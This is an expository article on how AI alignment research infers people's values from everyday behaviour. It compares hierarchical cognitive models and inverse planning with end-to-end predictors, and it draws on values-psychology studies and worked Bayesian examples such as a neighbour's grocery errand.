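# Inferring human values from everyday behaviour with cognitive models and with end-to-end predictors

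## What does it mean to infer values from everyday behaviour?

Inferring a person's values from behaviour means working out what is important to them from a record of what they do. Economists, cognitive scientists and builders of recommender systems have long worked on related problems, usually called learning preferences from choices. In artificial intelligence, the problem belongs to alignment research. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes this field as asking how to build systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. Everyday behaviour appeals to researchers as evidence because people act all day but seldom fill in questionnaires about their values. People also interpret one another's actions with little effort. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) cites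 evidence that six-month-old infants already distinguish other people's intentional actions from the motion of objects.

### From a value to an action

Suppose a woman carries a bag of bread, milk and eggs to an elderly neighbour's house. Her action is what a camera could record, such as walking there with the bag and ringing the doorbell. Her goal is the outcome she is trying to bring about, which is that the neighbour has groceries. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly define goals as mental representations of desired future outcomes that guide sustained behaviour. They distinguish goals from the actions that achieve them and from how much the outcome is worth.

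Her plan is the sequence of steps she has in mind, such as shopping after work and delivering before dinner. An intention is a goal together with a plan that she has committed to and is carrying out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, because people can want something very much without having settled on doing it. Once they have settled, they tend not to reopen the question, and they reason onwards from it, usually with only a partial plan. If the shop has no milk, the woman tries another shop. Holton and colleagues describe the same pattern in someone who has decided to make lasagne and drives across town for pasta sheets rather than switch to another recipe.

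The most obvious reading is that she values caring for others. A value is something a person holds important across many situations, so hers would extend beyond this errand and this neighbour. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz lists this breadth as a defining feature of values. He adds that each person ranks their values, and that the trade-off between the relevant ones guides an action. Here, caring for others competes with the appeal of a free evening. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, stress that values depend on context and change over time. This can be compatible with Schwartz's account, in which a value affects action only when the situation makes it relevant, so a fairly steady ranking can produce quite different behaviour on different days.

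Values are also often too abstract to steer anyone from minute to minute. Holton and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick: people take up a game for exercise or company, but once play begins they are trying to win. A record of the game would show a great deal about the goal of winning and rather little about why anyone turned up. (The vocabulary is not uniform, either. Holton and colleagues mostly use "intention" for the chosen goal itself, while other researchers use it for the plan that implements the goal.)

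### Why a forecast of the next action is not enough

A program with a year of records of the woman's Thursdays could predict the next delivery very well. But suppose the neighbour goes into hospital. An assistant acting on the woman's behalf then has to judge options that aren't in her records, such as arranging visits, feeding the neighbour's cat, or leaving her evening free. Visits are a good idea if she cares about the neighbour, but probably not if the deliveries were a paid errand, and the records look the same either way.

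Humans care about far more than their actions can show, so a system has to predict the rest from a limited sample. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty to the notion of a preference, which is formally just an ordering of two options and leaves out the reasons for it. Without those reasons, they argue, a model is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

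That argument depends on the word "endorse", because a forecast can be right about conduct that the person regrets. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. The case against forecasting can be overstated, though, since a general enough predictor might forecast what the woman would do about the hospital without any variable that stands for caring. Whether predictors are that general is an empirical question.

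### What the records contain

Four kinds of record come up most naturally, and each catches the grocery errand differently.

- In an activity diary, the person writes down what she did in each stretch of the day. "Took shopping to neighbour" already includes her own account of the goal, which makes diaries informative and also dependent on her memory and candour.
- A phone or location trace gives positions and times. It may show a stop at a supermarket, then a short walk, perhaps too short to tell the neighbour's house from her own.
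- Smart-home sensors register doors, motion and appliances. They would show a fridge door, a front door and twenty minutes of empty house.
- Computer use leaves searches, messages, purchases and clicks. A message asking whether the neighbour needs anything would reveal more than the other three records together, if it exists.

None of these records what a person values. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that real behavioural datasets have no true labels for beliefs and desires, so nobody can tell whether a model has recovered a mental state or only something correlated with it. They therefore used simulated pedestrians, whose preferences and beliefs the simulator fixes in advance, but whose behaviour is much tidier than real people's.

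### Two approaches

A hierarchical cognitive model specifies the steps in advance: values give rise to goals, goals to intentions and plans, and plans to actions. Its designers write down which values and goals are possible, how a person with given goals would plan, and how reliably people carry their plans out. To learn about someone, they reason backwards through those steps, asking which goals or values would have made a planner act as this person did. This is inverse planning, and in its usual form it is an application of Bayes' rule:

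$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for whatever the model attributes to the person. In the work of Evans and colleagues, it includes the person's beliefs, how much she values each outcome, and her tendency to give in to temptation. This approach is attractive because every quantity has a meaning, so one can ask what the person would do if she believed the shop was shut. Doering and colleagues object that designers must supply the planning rules and probabilities by hand, and that performance can suffer when real people break those rules. Such a mismatch between a model's assumptions and the process that produced the data is called misspecification.

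An end-to-end predictor maps past behaviour directly to future behaviour, or to a score on a values questionnaire, without modelling the steps in between. Engineers train it on the histories of many people, often using a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models). They don't specify what a goal is, so anything the network learns about motives is encoded in long lists of internal numbers, and a researcher who wants to infer values has to look for them there after training. The standard early example is ToMnet, a 2018 system that predicts what an agent will do from examples of its past behaviour. Doering and colleagues credit this line of work with flexibility and with generalising across agents, but they object that the internal numbers need not correspond to any particular belief or desire, so there is no obvious place to intervene to answer "what if?" questions.

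### Inverse reinforcement learning and noisy rationality

Much of the technical work on inferring values from actions uses inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and trains a system to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that when people infer one another's goals in everyday life, this can count as a form of the same inference.

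A reward function does not by itself amount to a value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise researchers for using the word "reward" for preferences, goals, intentions, desires and values alike. They also point out that the usual mathematical form, which adds up rewards moment by moment, cannot easily express the importance of keeping a promise unless the designer includes the relevant history in the description of each moment.

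Inferring rewards from behaviour requires an assumption about how people choose. If we assumed that people always take the best option, a single lapse would rule out every sensible hypothesis about what they value. Most researchers therefore assume noisy rationality (also called "Boltzmann rationality"), in which the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its worth.

$$P(a) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{worth}(a)\big)$$

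The parameter $\beta$ sets how consistently the person chooses the option they value more. Suppose that cooking dinner is worth 2 to someone and a takeaway is worth 1. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of cooking is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or about 73%. With $\beta = 0$ it is 50%, so the choice is random. With $\beta = 3$ it is about 95%, and it approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows.

An observer who sees only a person's choices cannot work out both $\beta$ and the gap in worth. Someone who cooks on 73% of evenings might have $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 1, or $\beta = 0.5$ and a gap of 2, so the observer has to get $\beta$ from somewhere else. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting $\beta$ too high does particular harm. This can happen because a high $\beta$ makes the observer read too much into a single choice. For example, an observer might be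 undecided whether cooking beats the takeaway by 1 or the takeaway beats cooking by 1. Seeing the person order one takeaway then multiplies the odds in favour of the takeaway by $e^\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is 2.7, which is mild evidence. At $\beta = 5$ it is 148, so the observer becomes almost certain that the person prefers the takeaway, even if they were only tired that evening.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives this formula by assuming only that people come within some margin of the best available reward. Adding as little further structure as possible (formally, maximising entropy) gives the exponential form, with a lower $\beta$ for a wider margin. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that researchers have used the model to explain how people bet and how they look at advertisements.

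The noisy-rationality model still has odd consequences. If a second, equally good takeaway opens on the same street, the predicted probability of cooking drops from 73% to 58% at $\beta = 1$, although the person has gained nothing that she would call a new option. A more serious problem is that human error is often systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports from simulations that inference goes badly wrong when the observer assumes noisy rationality but the person is short-sighted, though getting the kind of irrationality roughly right removes much of the error.

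### Two meanings of "hierarchical"

A hierarchical cognitive model represents levels within one mind, with values above goals and goals above plans. In statistics, "hierarchical" refers to individuals within a population. Each person has their own parameters, which follow a common distribution estimated from data on many people. That distribution serves as the population-level prior, which is what we expect of a new person before observing them.

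Suppose past data suggest that a new person will agree to help a neighbour 60% of the time, and that this expectation deserves as much weight as ten observations. If she then agrees to one request out of five, the estimate becomes (6 + 1)/(10 + 5), or 47%, well above the 20% in her own record. If she agrees to ten out of fifty, it becomes (6 + 10)/(10 + 50), or 27%, because her own record now carries most of the weight.

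A model can have either kind of hierarchy without the other. An end-to-end predictor trained on thousands of people has no levels of mind, but it learns regularities in people's behaviour that act as an implicit population-level prior. If such a predictor beats a cognitive model fitted to each person separately, the advantage may come from pooling data across people rather than from leaving out the mental steps.

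### What "generalises better" can mean

A claim that one approach generalises better across individuals could refer to any of four tests.

- A held-out person on the same task. The person's data played no part in training, but the task is the one on which the model trained.
- A new person with few observations. What counts is how fast predictions improve over the first handful of actions. Doering and colleagues, for instance, give their model fifteen earlier walks by the same simulated pedestrian.
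- A new population, such as pensioners in one country after training on students in another. Here the population-level prior may mislead.
- The same person in a new situation, like the woman after her neighbour has gone into hospital. Doering and colleagues come near to this by holding back two of their ten patterns of belief about which places are open.

A model that passes one test may still fail the others. If 80% of people choose the same action in a task, a model that predicts that action for everyone scores about 80% on held-out people, even though it has learned nothing about any of them.

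The target of the prediction varies too. It can be an action (she will walk next door at six), a goal (she wants the neighbour to have food) or a value (caring for others ranks high with her). An action is the easiest to check, because the researcher only has to wait and see whether it happens. To check a goal, a researcher can ask the person or watch whether she persists when something blocks her way. Checking a value takes evidence from many situations or the person's own testimony. In published work, the target is often closer to an action than the wording suggests. Doering and colleagues predict a destination, which is a goal, and their "desires" are standing preferences among six categories of place. Evans and colleagues set out to learn "what people value", but their model estimates how much someone likes a doughnut shop, a noodle shop and a vegetarian café.

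## How closely does everyday behaviour follow values?

How much a diary or phone trace can reveal about someone's values depends on how closely behaviour and values are related. Psychologists have mostly measured this by comparing people's answers to a values questionnaire with their own reports of what they do. They mostly find weak links, and different people often do the same thing for the sake of different values.

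### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of this research uses Schwartz's theory of basic values. The original version has ten values and the current one has nineteen, arranged in a circle in both. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one act can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change (independence, novelty) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement, power) lies opposite self-transcendence (caring for close others, strangers and nature). The circle could be divided into more or fewer values, because Schwartz regards the boundaries between neighbouring values as arbitrary, as Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues explain in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (2019).

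The questionnaire measures value traits, or what a person holds important in general. *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes these from value states, or what matters to the person during a particular act. "Value" ordinarily means the trait, while a state is closer to a person's reason for a single act.

### A year of acts and nineteen values

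*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) first examines values as traits. In this part of the research, 703 Polish people reported how often in the past year they had done each of 209 ordinary things, from washing dishes to visiting a casino. The list came from an existing inventory that was not designed to study values, whereas many earlier studies had picked acts that plainly express some value. About two weeks later, the same people filled in the values questionnaire. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their rating of each value, so that the scores show how important each value is relative to that person's other values. They also adjusted for age and gender.

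The table lists the act most strongly correlated with each value. A negative correlation means that people who rank the value higher do the act less.

| Value | What it holds important | Most closely tied act | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction (thought) | Forming one's own ideas | Buying a book | 0.32 |
| Self-direction (action) | Deciding for oneself what to do | Saying grace at a meal | −0.17 |
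| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Getting drunk | 0.21 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Getting drunk | 0.26 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Following a religious programme | −0.21 |
| Power (dominance) | Control over people | Ironing | −0.17 |
| Power (resources) | Control over wealth | Reading a sacred text | −0.28 |
| Face | One's public image | Reading a book about religion | −0.17 |
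| Security (personal) | One's own safety | Reading poetry | −0.20 |
| Security (societal) | A stable society | Following a religious programme | 0.19 |
| Tradition | Family, cultural or religious customs | Following a religious programme | 0.37 |
| Conformity (rules) | Obeying rules | Getting drunk | −0.19 |
| Conformity (interpersonal) | Not upsetting people | Saying grace at a meal | 0.18 |
| Humility | Not overrating oneself | Using an MP3 player | −0.20 |
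| Universalism (nature) | Protecting nature | Changing a habit for the environment | 0.25 |
| Universalism (concern) | Justice for everyone | Reading a sacred text | 0.18 |
| Universalism (tolerance) | Understanding people who differ | Cleaning the house | 0.16 |
| Benevolence (caring) | The welfare of people close to one | Reading a fashion book | −0.15 |
| Benevolence (dependability) | Being reliable towards them | Having a hangover | −0.16 |

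Even the largest correlation, 0.37, means that the two measures share about 14% of their variation (the square of the correlation). If both measures followed a bell curve, someone who follows religious programmes more than the median person would have about a 62% chance of ranking tradition higher than the median person does, compared with 50% if the two measures were unrelated.

Skimina and colleagues found a clear pattern for only four values: self-direction in thought, stimulation, tradition and universalism towards nature. Six more had a faint pattern, and nine had none. Those nine include caring for close others, the value we would most like to infer from the grocery errand. Its strongest positive correlation was with writing poetry, at 0.12. This is too weak to interpret, because in a sample of this size the largest of 209 correlations would be around 0.11 even if none of the acts were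 related to the value. The lack of a pattern is partly due to the inventory, which included few acts of work or of dealing with other people, and none that plainly served the welfare of family and friends. We therefore can't tell from this study how strongly helping a neighbour would have correlated with caring.

More acts do help. When the researchers added up the ten acts most closely tied to each value, the totals correlated with the values at 0.25 to 0.45, with an average of 0.32. (They picked the acts and computed the totals on the same people, so the figures are probably somewhat high for anyone new.) But there is a limit to what adding can do. If each of $n$ acts correlates $r$ with a value and $c$ with every other act, their simple total correlates with the value at

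$$r_n = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)c}}$$

If each act correlates with a value at $r = 0.15$ and with each other act at $c = 0.1$ (made-up but plausible figures), the average of ten acts correlates with the value at 0.34, and the average of a hundred at 0.45. No number of acts gets past 0.47, because the acts share causes other than the value. Personality is a likely one. *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (Skimina, 2020) found that personality traits predict everyday activities about as well as values do. So a house full of books could come from a high regard for independent thought, a curious temperament, or both.

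### What mattered at the time

To study value states, Skimina and colleagues recruited 374 Poles, mostly young women, whose phones prompted them at seven random times a day for a week. At each prompt, they typed what they had been doing for the past fifteen minutes and said whether they had chosen to do it. They then rated how important nine values had been to them during the activity, with each value worded as a simple aim, such as helping people they cared about or avoiding danger. Participants reported 13,873 acts, and the researchers analysed 9,416 that they had chosen freely. For each value, the researchers picked out the acts with unusually high ratings and sorted them into 88 kinds of activity.

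Some of the results are predictable. Watching television made up 23% of the acts most strongly tied to enjoyment, and preparing for school made up 18% of those tied to achievement. Travelling in a vehicle was the leading activity for avoiding danger (21%), and cooking was the leading activity for caring (12%), followed by cleaning and laundry (8%). The pattern is much less clear when one starts from the activity and asks which values people had in mind. The shares below refer only to the strongest links, so they don't mean, for example, that people do 27% of all cooking out of care.

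| Activity | Most frequent value | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching television | Enjoyment, 49% | Novelty, 16% | Own advantage, 11% |
| Travelling in a vehicle | Avoiding danger, 44% | Helping strangers, 14% | Caring, 12% |
| Cleaning and laundry | Caring, 36% | Meeting expectations, 19% | Achievement, 12% |
| Working | Helping strangers, 36% | Meeting expectations, 21% | Achievement, 15% |
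| Cooking | Caring, 27% | Own advantage, 18% | Meeting expectations or helping strangers, 11% each |
| Exercise | Achievement, 20% | Own advantage, 18% | Enjoyment, 15% |
| Shopping | Caring or own advantage, 19% each | Helping strangers, 17% | Avoiding danger, 14% |

Only three of the seventeen most common activities had one clearly dominant value. Shopping, the first half of the grocery errand, is close to the worst case.

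The ratings are also flawed because people seem to have misread some of the items. The researchers meant "gain some advantage for yourself" to capture power over resources, but it dominated the ratings for sleeping more than for any other activity. People apparently took it to cover anything that did them good. They also seem to have read helping a stranger partly as doing what others expected, which would explain why it scored highest for work. A model trained on such ratings would learn these misreadings too.

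Value states also follow value traits only loosely. Skimina and colleagues (2018) report that the ranking of values during acts differed substantially from people's general ranking, and they suggest that the importance of a state depends more on the situation. An act can also bring to mind a value that did not help cause it. Skimina gives the example of someone who goes to church because she values tradition and, once there, prays for her family. In the year-long data, praying correlated 0.34 with the tradition trait and only 0.01 with the caring trait, yet caring was one of the states that accompanied religious practice.

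### Company and freedom to choose

People said that about 31% of their recorded acts were imposed on them by another person or by circumstances. Skimina and colleagues found that ratings made during chosen acts reproduced Schwartz's circle, with compatible values rising together and opposed ones rising at different times, while ratings made during imposed acts did not. An observer inferring values from behaviour would therefore benefit from discounting imposed acts, but cannot tell from a location trace whether someone went to the office by choice.

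There is less evidence on whom people spend time with. *Explaining everyday behaviours and situational context by personality metatraits and higher‐order values* (Skimina and Cieciuch, 2020) used the same week of prompts to study whom people were with and how free they felt. According to Skimina's summary, people's position between openness to change and conservation predicted their activities, company and sense of freedom better than their position between self-enhancement and self-transcendence did, though effects over a single week were small. Because company and freedom are outcomes in this analysis, it suggests that people with different values end up in different situations, but it doesn't show whether company changes how values affect behaviour.

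### Reasons and beliefs

Putting goals between acts and values can help explain the many-to-many pattern. Market researchers call the resulting sequences means-end chains. They trace them by asking a customer why a product feature matters to her, then why that answer matters, until she names something she values in itself. The woman with the groceries might say they are for her neighbour's dinner, and that the dinner matters because she values caring for others. She might equally say she is keeping a promise or protecting her good name in the street. Caring for others can also lead to phone calls, hospital visits and feeding the cat.

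According to action identification theory, which the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed in the 1980s, people can describe the same act at several levels, from carrying a bag to delivering food to being a good neighbour. They tend to use lower-level descriptions when an act gets difficult. Someone who writes only "went shopping" in a diary may therefore still have had a further reason for going.

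There is some evidence that values influence choices by changing how attractive the options seem. Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people chose between two options in imagined situations. Participants' values predicted their choices, but had no further effect once the researchers accounted for how attractive each option seemed to them.

A value can also appear unrelated to a behaviour because people do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose half of a population works long hours to get ahead and the other half to meet other people's expectations. Valuing achievement might then predict longer hours in the first group and shorter hours in the second, and the correlation across the whole population could be zero. Psychologists call such behaviours value-ambivalent, and Skimina and colleagues found several candidates, including work, sleep and creative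 hobbies.

Ponizovskiy and colleagues argue that an act is connected to a person's value by that person's belief that the act serves it. Someone who cares about nature will favour electric cars if she thinks they are cleaner, and oppose them if she thinks they do more harm. To test this, they gave 1,724 online participants three short stories about a choice and varied the details so that the same choice seemed to promote a value, work against it, or do neither.

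One story was about whether to hire an immigrant for an IT job. When it mentioned that he had suffered discrimination, each extra point on concern for justice was associated with a rise of 0.52 in the intention to hire him, on a seven-point scale. When it mentioned accusations of sexual harassment, each extra point was associated with a fall of 0.39. The other stories were about sharing a ride with a stranger and taking a strict or a freewheeling course. In all three, the link between value and intention was positive in one version and negative in the other, although the positive slope for the ride was only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

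This is good evidence that beliefs can reverse the link between a value and a behaviour, although participants only reported their intentions in imagined choices, not what they actually did. The hiring story also changed the facts about the applicant, so it shows how people respond to different information more directly than it shows why two people with the same information differ. Explaining the second is harder for anyone inferring values from a record of behaviour.

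### Where the reasons could come from

A fixed rule that treats shopping as evidence that someone values caring for others would be wrong for most shopping trips, whether a cognitive model or an end-to-end predictor used it. The designers of a hierarchical cognitive model can avoid such a rule by including people's goals and their beliefs about what each act achieves, but they still have to get each person's beliefs right. If they assume that everyone thinks electric cars are clean, their model will treat a sceptic's choice of a petrol car as evidence of indifference to nature.

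An end-to-end predictor trained to turn acts into value scores has a similar difficulty, because it learns the beliefs typical of its training population. Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite research in which saving water was a typical expression of environmentalism in Brazil but not in Britain, while the choice of transport was typical in Britain but not in Brazil. A predictor trained in one country could give the wrong weight to both acts in the other.

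Defenders of end-to-end prediction can reasonably reply that the correlations in the Polish data don't limit what a model could extract from a long and detailed record, because they match one act with one value and leave out the act's context. If the woman's messages mention her neighbour's bad hip, and the deliveries stop whenever the neighbour's daughter visits, a network might infer the reason unaided. Many of the necessary beliefs are also widely shared. Participants who read a version of the ride story that only vaguely mentioned mixed reviews still tended to be warier the more they valued safety, and Ponizovskiy and colleagues suppose that these participants drew on general beliefs about trusting strangers. A predictor could learn such beliefs from other people's behaviour.

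The Polish studies don't test this reply. Testing it would require something like predicting people's questionnaire answers from their digital traces. The reply also depends on the record containing some evidence of people's reasons. In the week-long study, the record contained this evidence only because the researchers asked people whether they had chosen each act and what had mattered to them while they did it.

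## How does a hierarchical cognitive model get from actions to values?

Most records of behaviour leave out people's reasons. A hierarchical cognitive model therefore lists the reasons a person might have had and calculates how probable her actions would have been under each. Its designers express these possibilities as a generative model, which describes how behaviour is produced step by step: the person picks a value, picks a goal that suits it, plans how to reach the goal, and acts on the plan.

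### The generative model and its inversion

The designers have to specify three sets of probabilities.

- $P(v)$ is the prior, or how probable each value $v$ is before anyone has observed the person.
- $P(g \mid v)$ is how often someone with that value pursues goal $g$.
- $P(a \mid g, s)$ is how probable action $a$ is for someone who pursues the goal in situation $s$. It comes from a planner, a program that works out how to reach a goal.

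The observer sees the action and the situation but not the goal, so when she applies Bayes' rule she adds up over all the goals that the person might have had:

$$P(v \mid a, s) \propto P(v) \sum_g P(g \mid v)\, P(a \mid g, s)$$

With records of $T$ days, and a person who picks a goal afresh each day, the sum for each day multiplies the result so far:

$$P(v \mid a_{1:T}, s_{1:T}) \propto P(v) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \sum_g P(g \mid v)\, P(a_t \mid g, s_t)$$

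These formulas assume that a value affects actions only through goals, and that the situation affects how people pursue a goal but not which goal they have. The second assumption is doubtful because the situation seems to strongly influence what matters to people at the time. Designers can drop it by letting the goal depend on the situation too, but then they must estimate many more probabilities.

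Researchers usually compute the probabilities of actions rather than setting them by hand. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use a planner to estimate, for each goal, the lowest cost of any plan that starts with each available action. The noisy-rationality formula then turns these costs into probabilities. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) also uses plan costs to set the prior over goals, assuming that people are more likely to adopt nearby goals.

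Ying and colleagues also include the person's beliefs, so their planner uses what she thinks is true rather than what is true. A model could use these beliefs to represent the difference between someone who thinks electric cars are clean and someone who doesn't. But the observer then has to infer beliefs and goals together from the same actions.

In a test of the model, 206 Americans played a treasure hunt in which they could pay a little to watch another player who knew where to find the amulets that open barriers. The model inferred the other player's goal and calculated how long it was worth watching. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with how long people watched, about the same as the correlation between two halves of the participants (0.80). This is good evidence that people reason about one another in roughly this way, at least in a maze with three possible goals. It isn't evidence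 about values, because the model, like most published inverse planning models, starts from goals and doesn't include values.

Adding values takes only one more table of probabilities, $P(g \mid v)$. This table is hard to justify because the questionnaire studies found only weak links between values and everyday acts.

### The grocery case in numbers

The woman who takes groceries to her neighbour can serve as an example, with made-up numbers. The observer thinks her leading value is either caring for others or health, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Every day she picks one of two goals, helping the neighbour or getting exercise. She picks helping with probability 0.7 if caring is her leading value, and 0.2 if health is. She has no car, so she takes the groceries on foot. She does this with probability 0.4 on a day when her goal is to help, and 0.1 on a day when her goal is exercise,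 since walking with a bag is also exercise.

One day she walks over with groceries.

| | Caring leads | Health leads |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the walk | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| She wants to help, and walks over | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| She wants exercise, and walks over | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| She walks over, for either reason | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Probability after the walk | 0.66 | 0.34 |

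The last row is 0.31 and 0.16, each multiplied by the prior and then rescaled so that they add up to 1. From the same numbers, the probability that her goal that day was to help rises from 0.45 to 0.77, so the walk is better evidence about the day's goal than about her value. Even if she told the observer that she was helping, the probability that caring is her top value would rise only to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 0.78, because people who put health first sometimes help their neighbours too.

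Then she gets a car. The planner now has a new option to consider: if she wants to help, she drives over with probability 0.8, and if she wants exercise, with probability 0.05. Driving therefore has a probability of 0.575 if caring leads (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05) and 0.20 if health leads (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05). Before she has ever driven anywhere, the model predicts that she will drive over with probability

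$$0.66 \times 0.575 + 0.34 \times 0.20 \approx 0.45$$

If she drives, the probability that caring is her leading value rises to 0.85. Driving is stronger evidence than walking because she might walk for the exercise.

A predictor fitted only to this woman's days without a car has no basis for the forecast of 0.45, because its data contain no driving. A predictor trained on many people may well have one, since some of them will have bought cars and changed their habits. Observing the woman's walk raised the cognitive model's forecast by only six percentage points, from 0.39. Most of the forecast therefore comes from the prior and from the planner's information about what cars are good for, all of which the designers supplied.

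The result also depends on which goals are listed. If she were running a paid errand, the formula would still divide all the probability between helping and exercise.

### What other people's data contribute

The prior of 0.5 made a large difference too. One walk would raise the probability to 0.89 if 80% of people like her put caring first, but only to 0.33 if 20% did. For someone new, the population-level prior can easily matter more than the first few things we see them do.

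Data on other people can also help the observer estimate how often this woman helps when she has the chance. Suppose that people help 70% of the time on average, and that a Beta(7, 3) distribution describes how they vary around the average. (A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion.) The estimate for someone who has helped $h$ times out of $n$ is then

$$\frac{7 + h}{10 + n}$$

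If she has helped on 2 occasions out of 4, the estimate is 9/14, or 0.64. If she has helped on 50 out of 100, it is 57/110, or 0.52. Her own record is 50% in both cases, but the longer record counts for more, so the second estimate is closer to 50%.

The prior counts for as much as ten observations because people in this imagined population are fairly alike, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If people differed much more around the same average, the distribution might be Beta(0.7, 0.3), which counts for only one observation. Two helpful acts out of four would then give an estimate of 0.54. The data on many people determine both the first guess about a new person and how much each new observation changes it.

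This formula estimates the frequency of an act. To infer a value from that frequency, the observer also needs the probabilities that link values to goals and goals to acts.

### Subgoals and planning in chunks

The grocery errand has stages, and the woman's trip to the supermarket would seem odd to someone who knew only that she was heading for her neighbour's house. In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016) explain such detours with a planner that has a list of subgoals to reach in order. Their model splits the observed path wherever the person reaches a subgoal, scores each piece as a noisily rational attempt to reach the next one, and multiplies the scores. A list that the path doesn't complete gets a probability of zero.

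An experiment compared the model with the judgements of 29 American adults about an imaginary warehouse. For each job, a worker had to deliver one to three items to a destination and could pick up extra items on the way. Participants saw eight paths for a job and had to work out how many lists of items had produced the paths and what was on each list.

Going out of one's way for an item is strong evidence that it is on the list, but passing it on the shortest route proves little. In the model, each step lowers utility by 2 and $\beta$ is 6, so a move that adds two steps to the route is $e^{24}$ times less probable than a move along the shortest route, unless an item on the list explains it. Items on the shortest route can also be identified if they turn up too regularly. In one job, every path was efficient, but people and the model both inferred that there were two lists of one item each,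 because the alternative was too much of a coincidence.

Participants were not told how many lists there were, so Nakahashi and colleagues used a prior called a Dirichlet process, which allows any number of lists but favours reusing one that already explains another path. The model's predictions correlated 0.97 with people's judgements, compared with 0.64 for a version that analysed each path on its own and 0.50 for a simpler rule that assumed the worker wanted everything picked up.

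People's judgements could be wrong, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the model finds the right subgoals. A second experiment addressed this with simulated workers whose lists the researchers knew. After seeing only a few paths, a simulated helper that used the model was almost as useful as one that knew the lists. Unlike real shoppers, these workers always took an optimal route. With $\beta$ as high as in the first experiment, the model would infer a subgoal in every aisle that a shopper wandered into.

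Subgoals are things the person wants to get done. People also divide their plans for convenience, by relying on routines they already know. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan give the example of a taxi driver whose workplace is next to his passenger's destination. He knows the way to work, so he drives there first and then doubles back, although a shorter route exists. An observer who assumed he had compared every route would have to conclude that he took the detour because he liked something about it, such as the streets along the way.

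Cundy and Filan therefore let the person choose among "options", each of which is either a single step or a whole routine such as driving to work. The choice among options is noisily rational, and the person is more reliable at carrying out a routine than at choosing the right one. The observer sees only the steps, so she has to add up over all the sequences of options that could have produced them:

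$$P(\text{steps} \mid \theta) = \sum_i P(\text{steps} \mid \text{options}_i)\, P(\text{options}_i \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's reward function. This version did better than one without routines on both simulated taxi drivers and people playing a navigation game on Wikipedia.

So a detour points to something the person wants in the warehouse model, but in the taxi model it may show only what she is used to. If the woman always goes via the supermarket, then to tell which explanation is right we would need to see her route on a day when she has nothing to buy. The distinction matters for values because a routine may long outlast the reason someone adopted it.

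### People who plan badly

People sometimes slip when carrying out a good plan, but they also make plans that were never going to work. Noisy rationality accounts only for the slips, because it assumes that a person knows the best course of action from every position. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models the bad plans by limiting the planner's search instead of adding noise to its output. The simulated person searches a little way ahead, acts on the best plan found so far, and then searches again.

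Suppose that the woman drives to a shop that is closed. If she knows the opening hours, the probability that she would do this is perhaps 0.01 if she wants groceries and 0.05 if she is on her way to the gym next door. The drive then counts five to one against the goal of helping. But if there is a 20% chance that she didn't check the hours, in which case she would drive there for groceries with probability 0.8, the probability under the goal of helping becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.17. The same drive now counts more than three to one in favour of helping.

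*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) goes further by modelling three kinds of mistake. People can pursue a mistaken goal, make a poor plan, or slip when carrying out a good one. To find out how much each kind contributes, the researchers compared the full model with versions that lacked one of the three, and with the usual noisy-rationality model. They expected the usual model to explain mistaken goals and plans less well, because it accounts only for slips.

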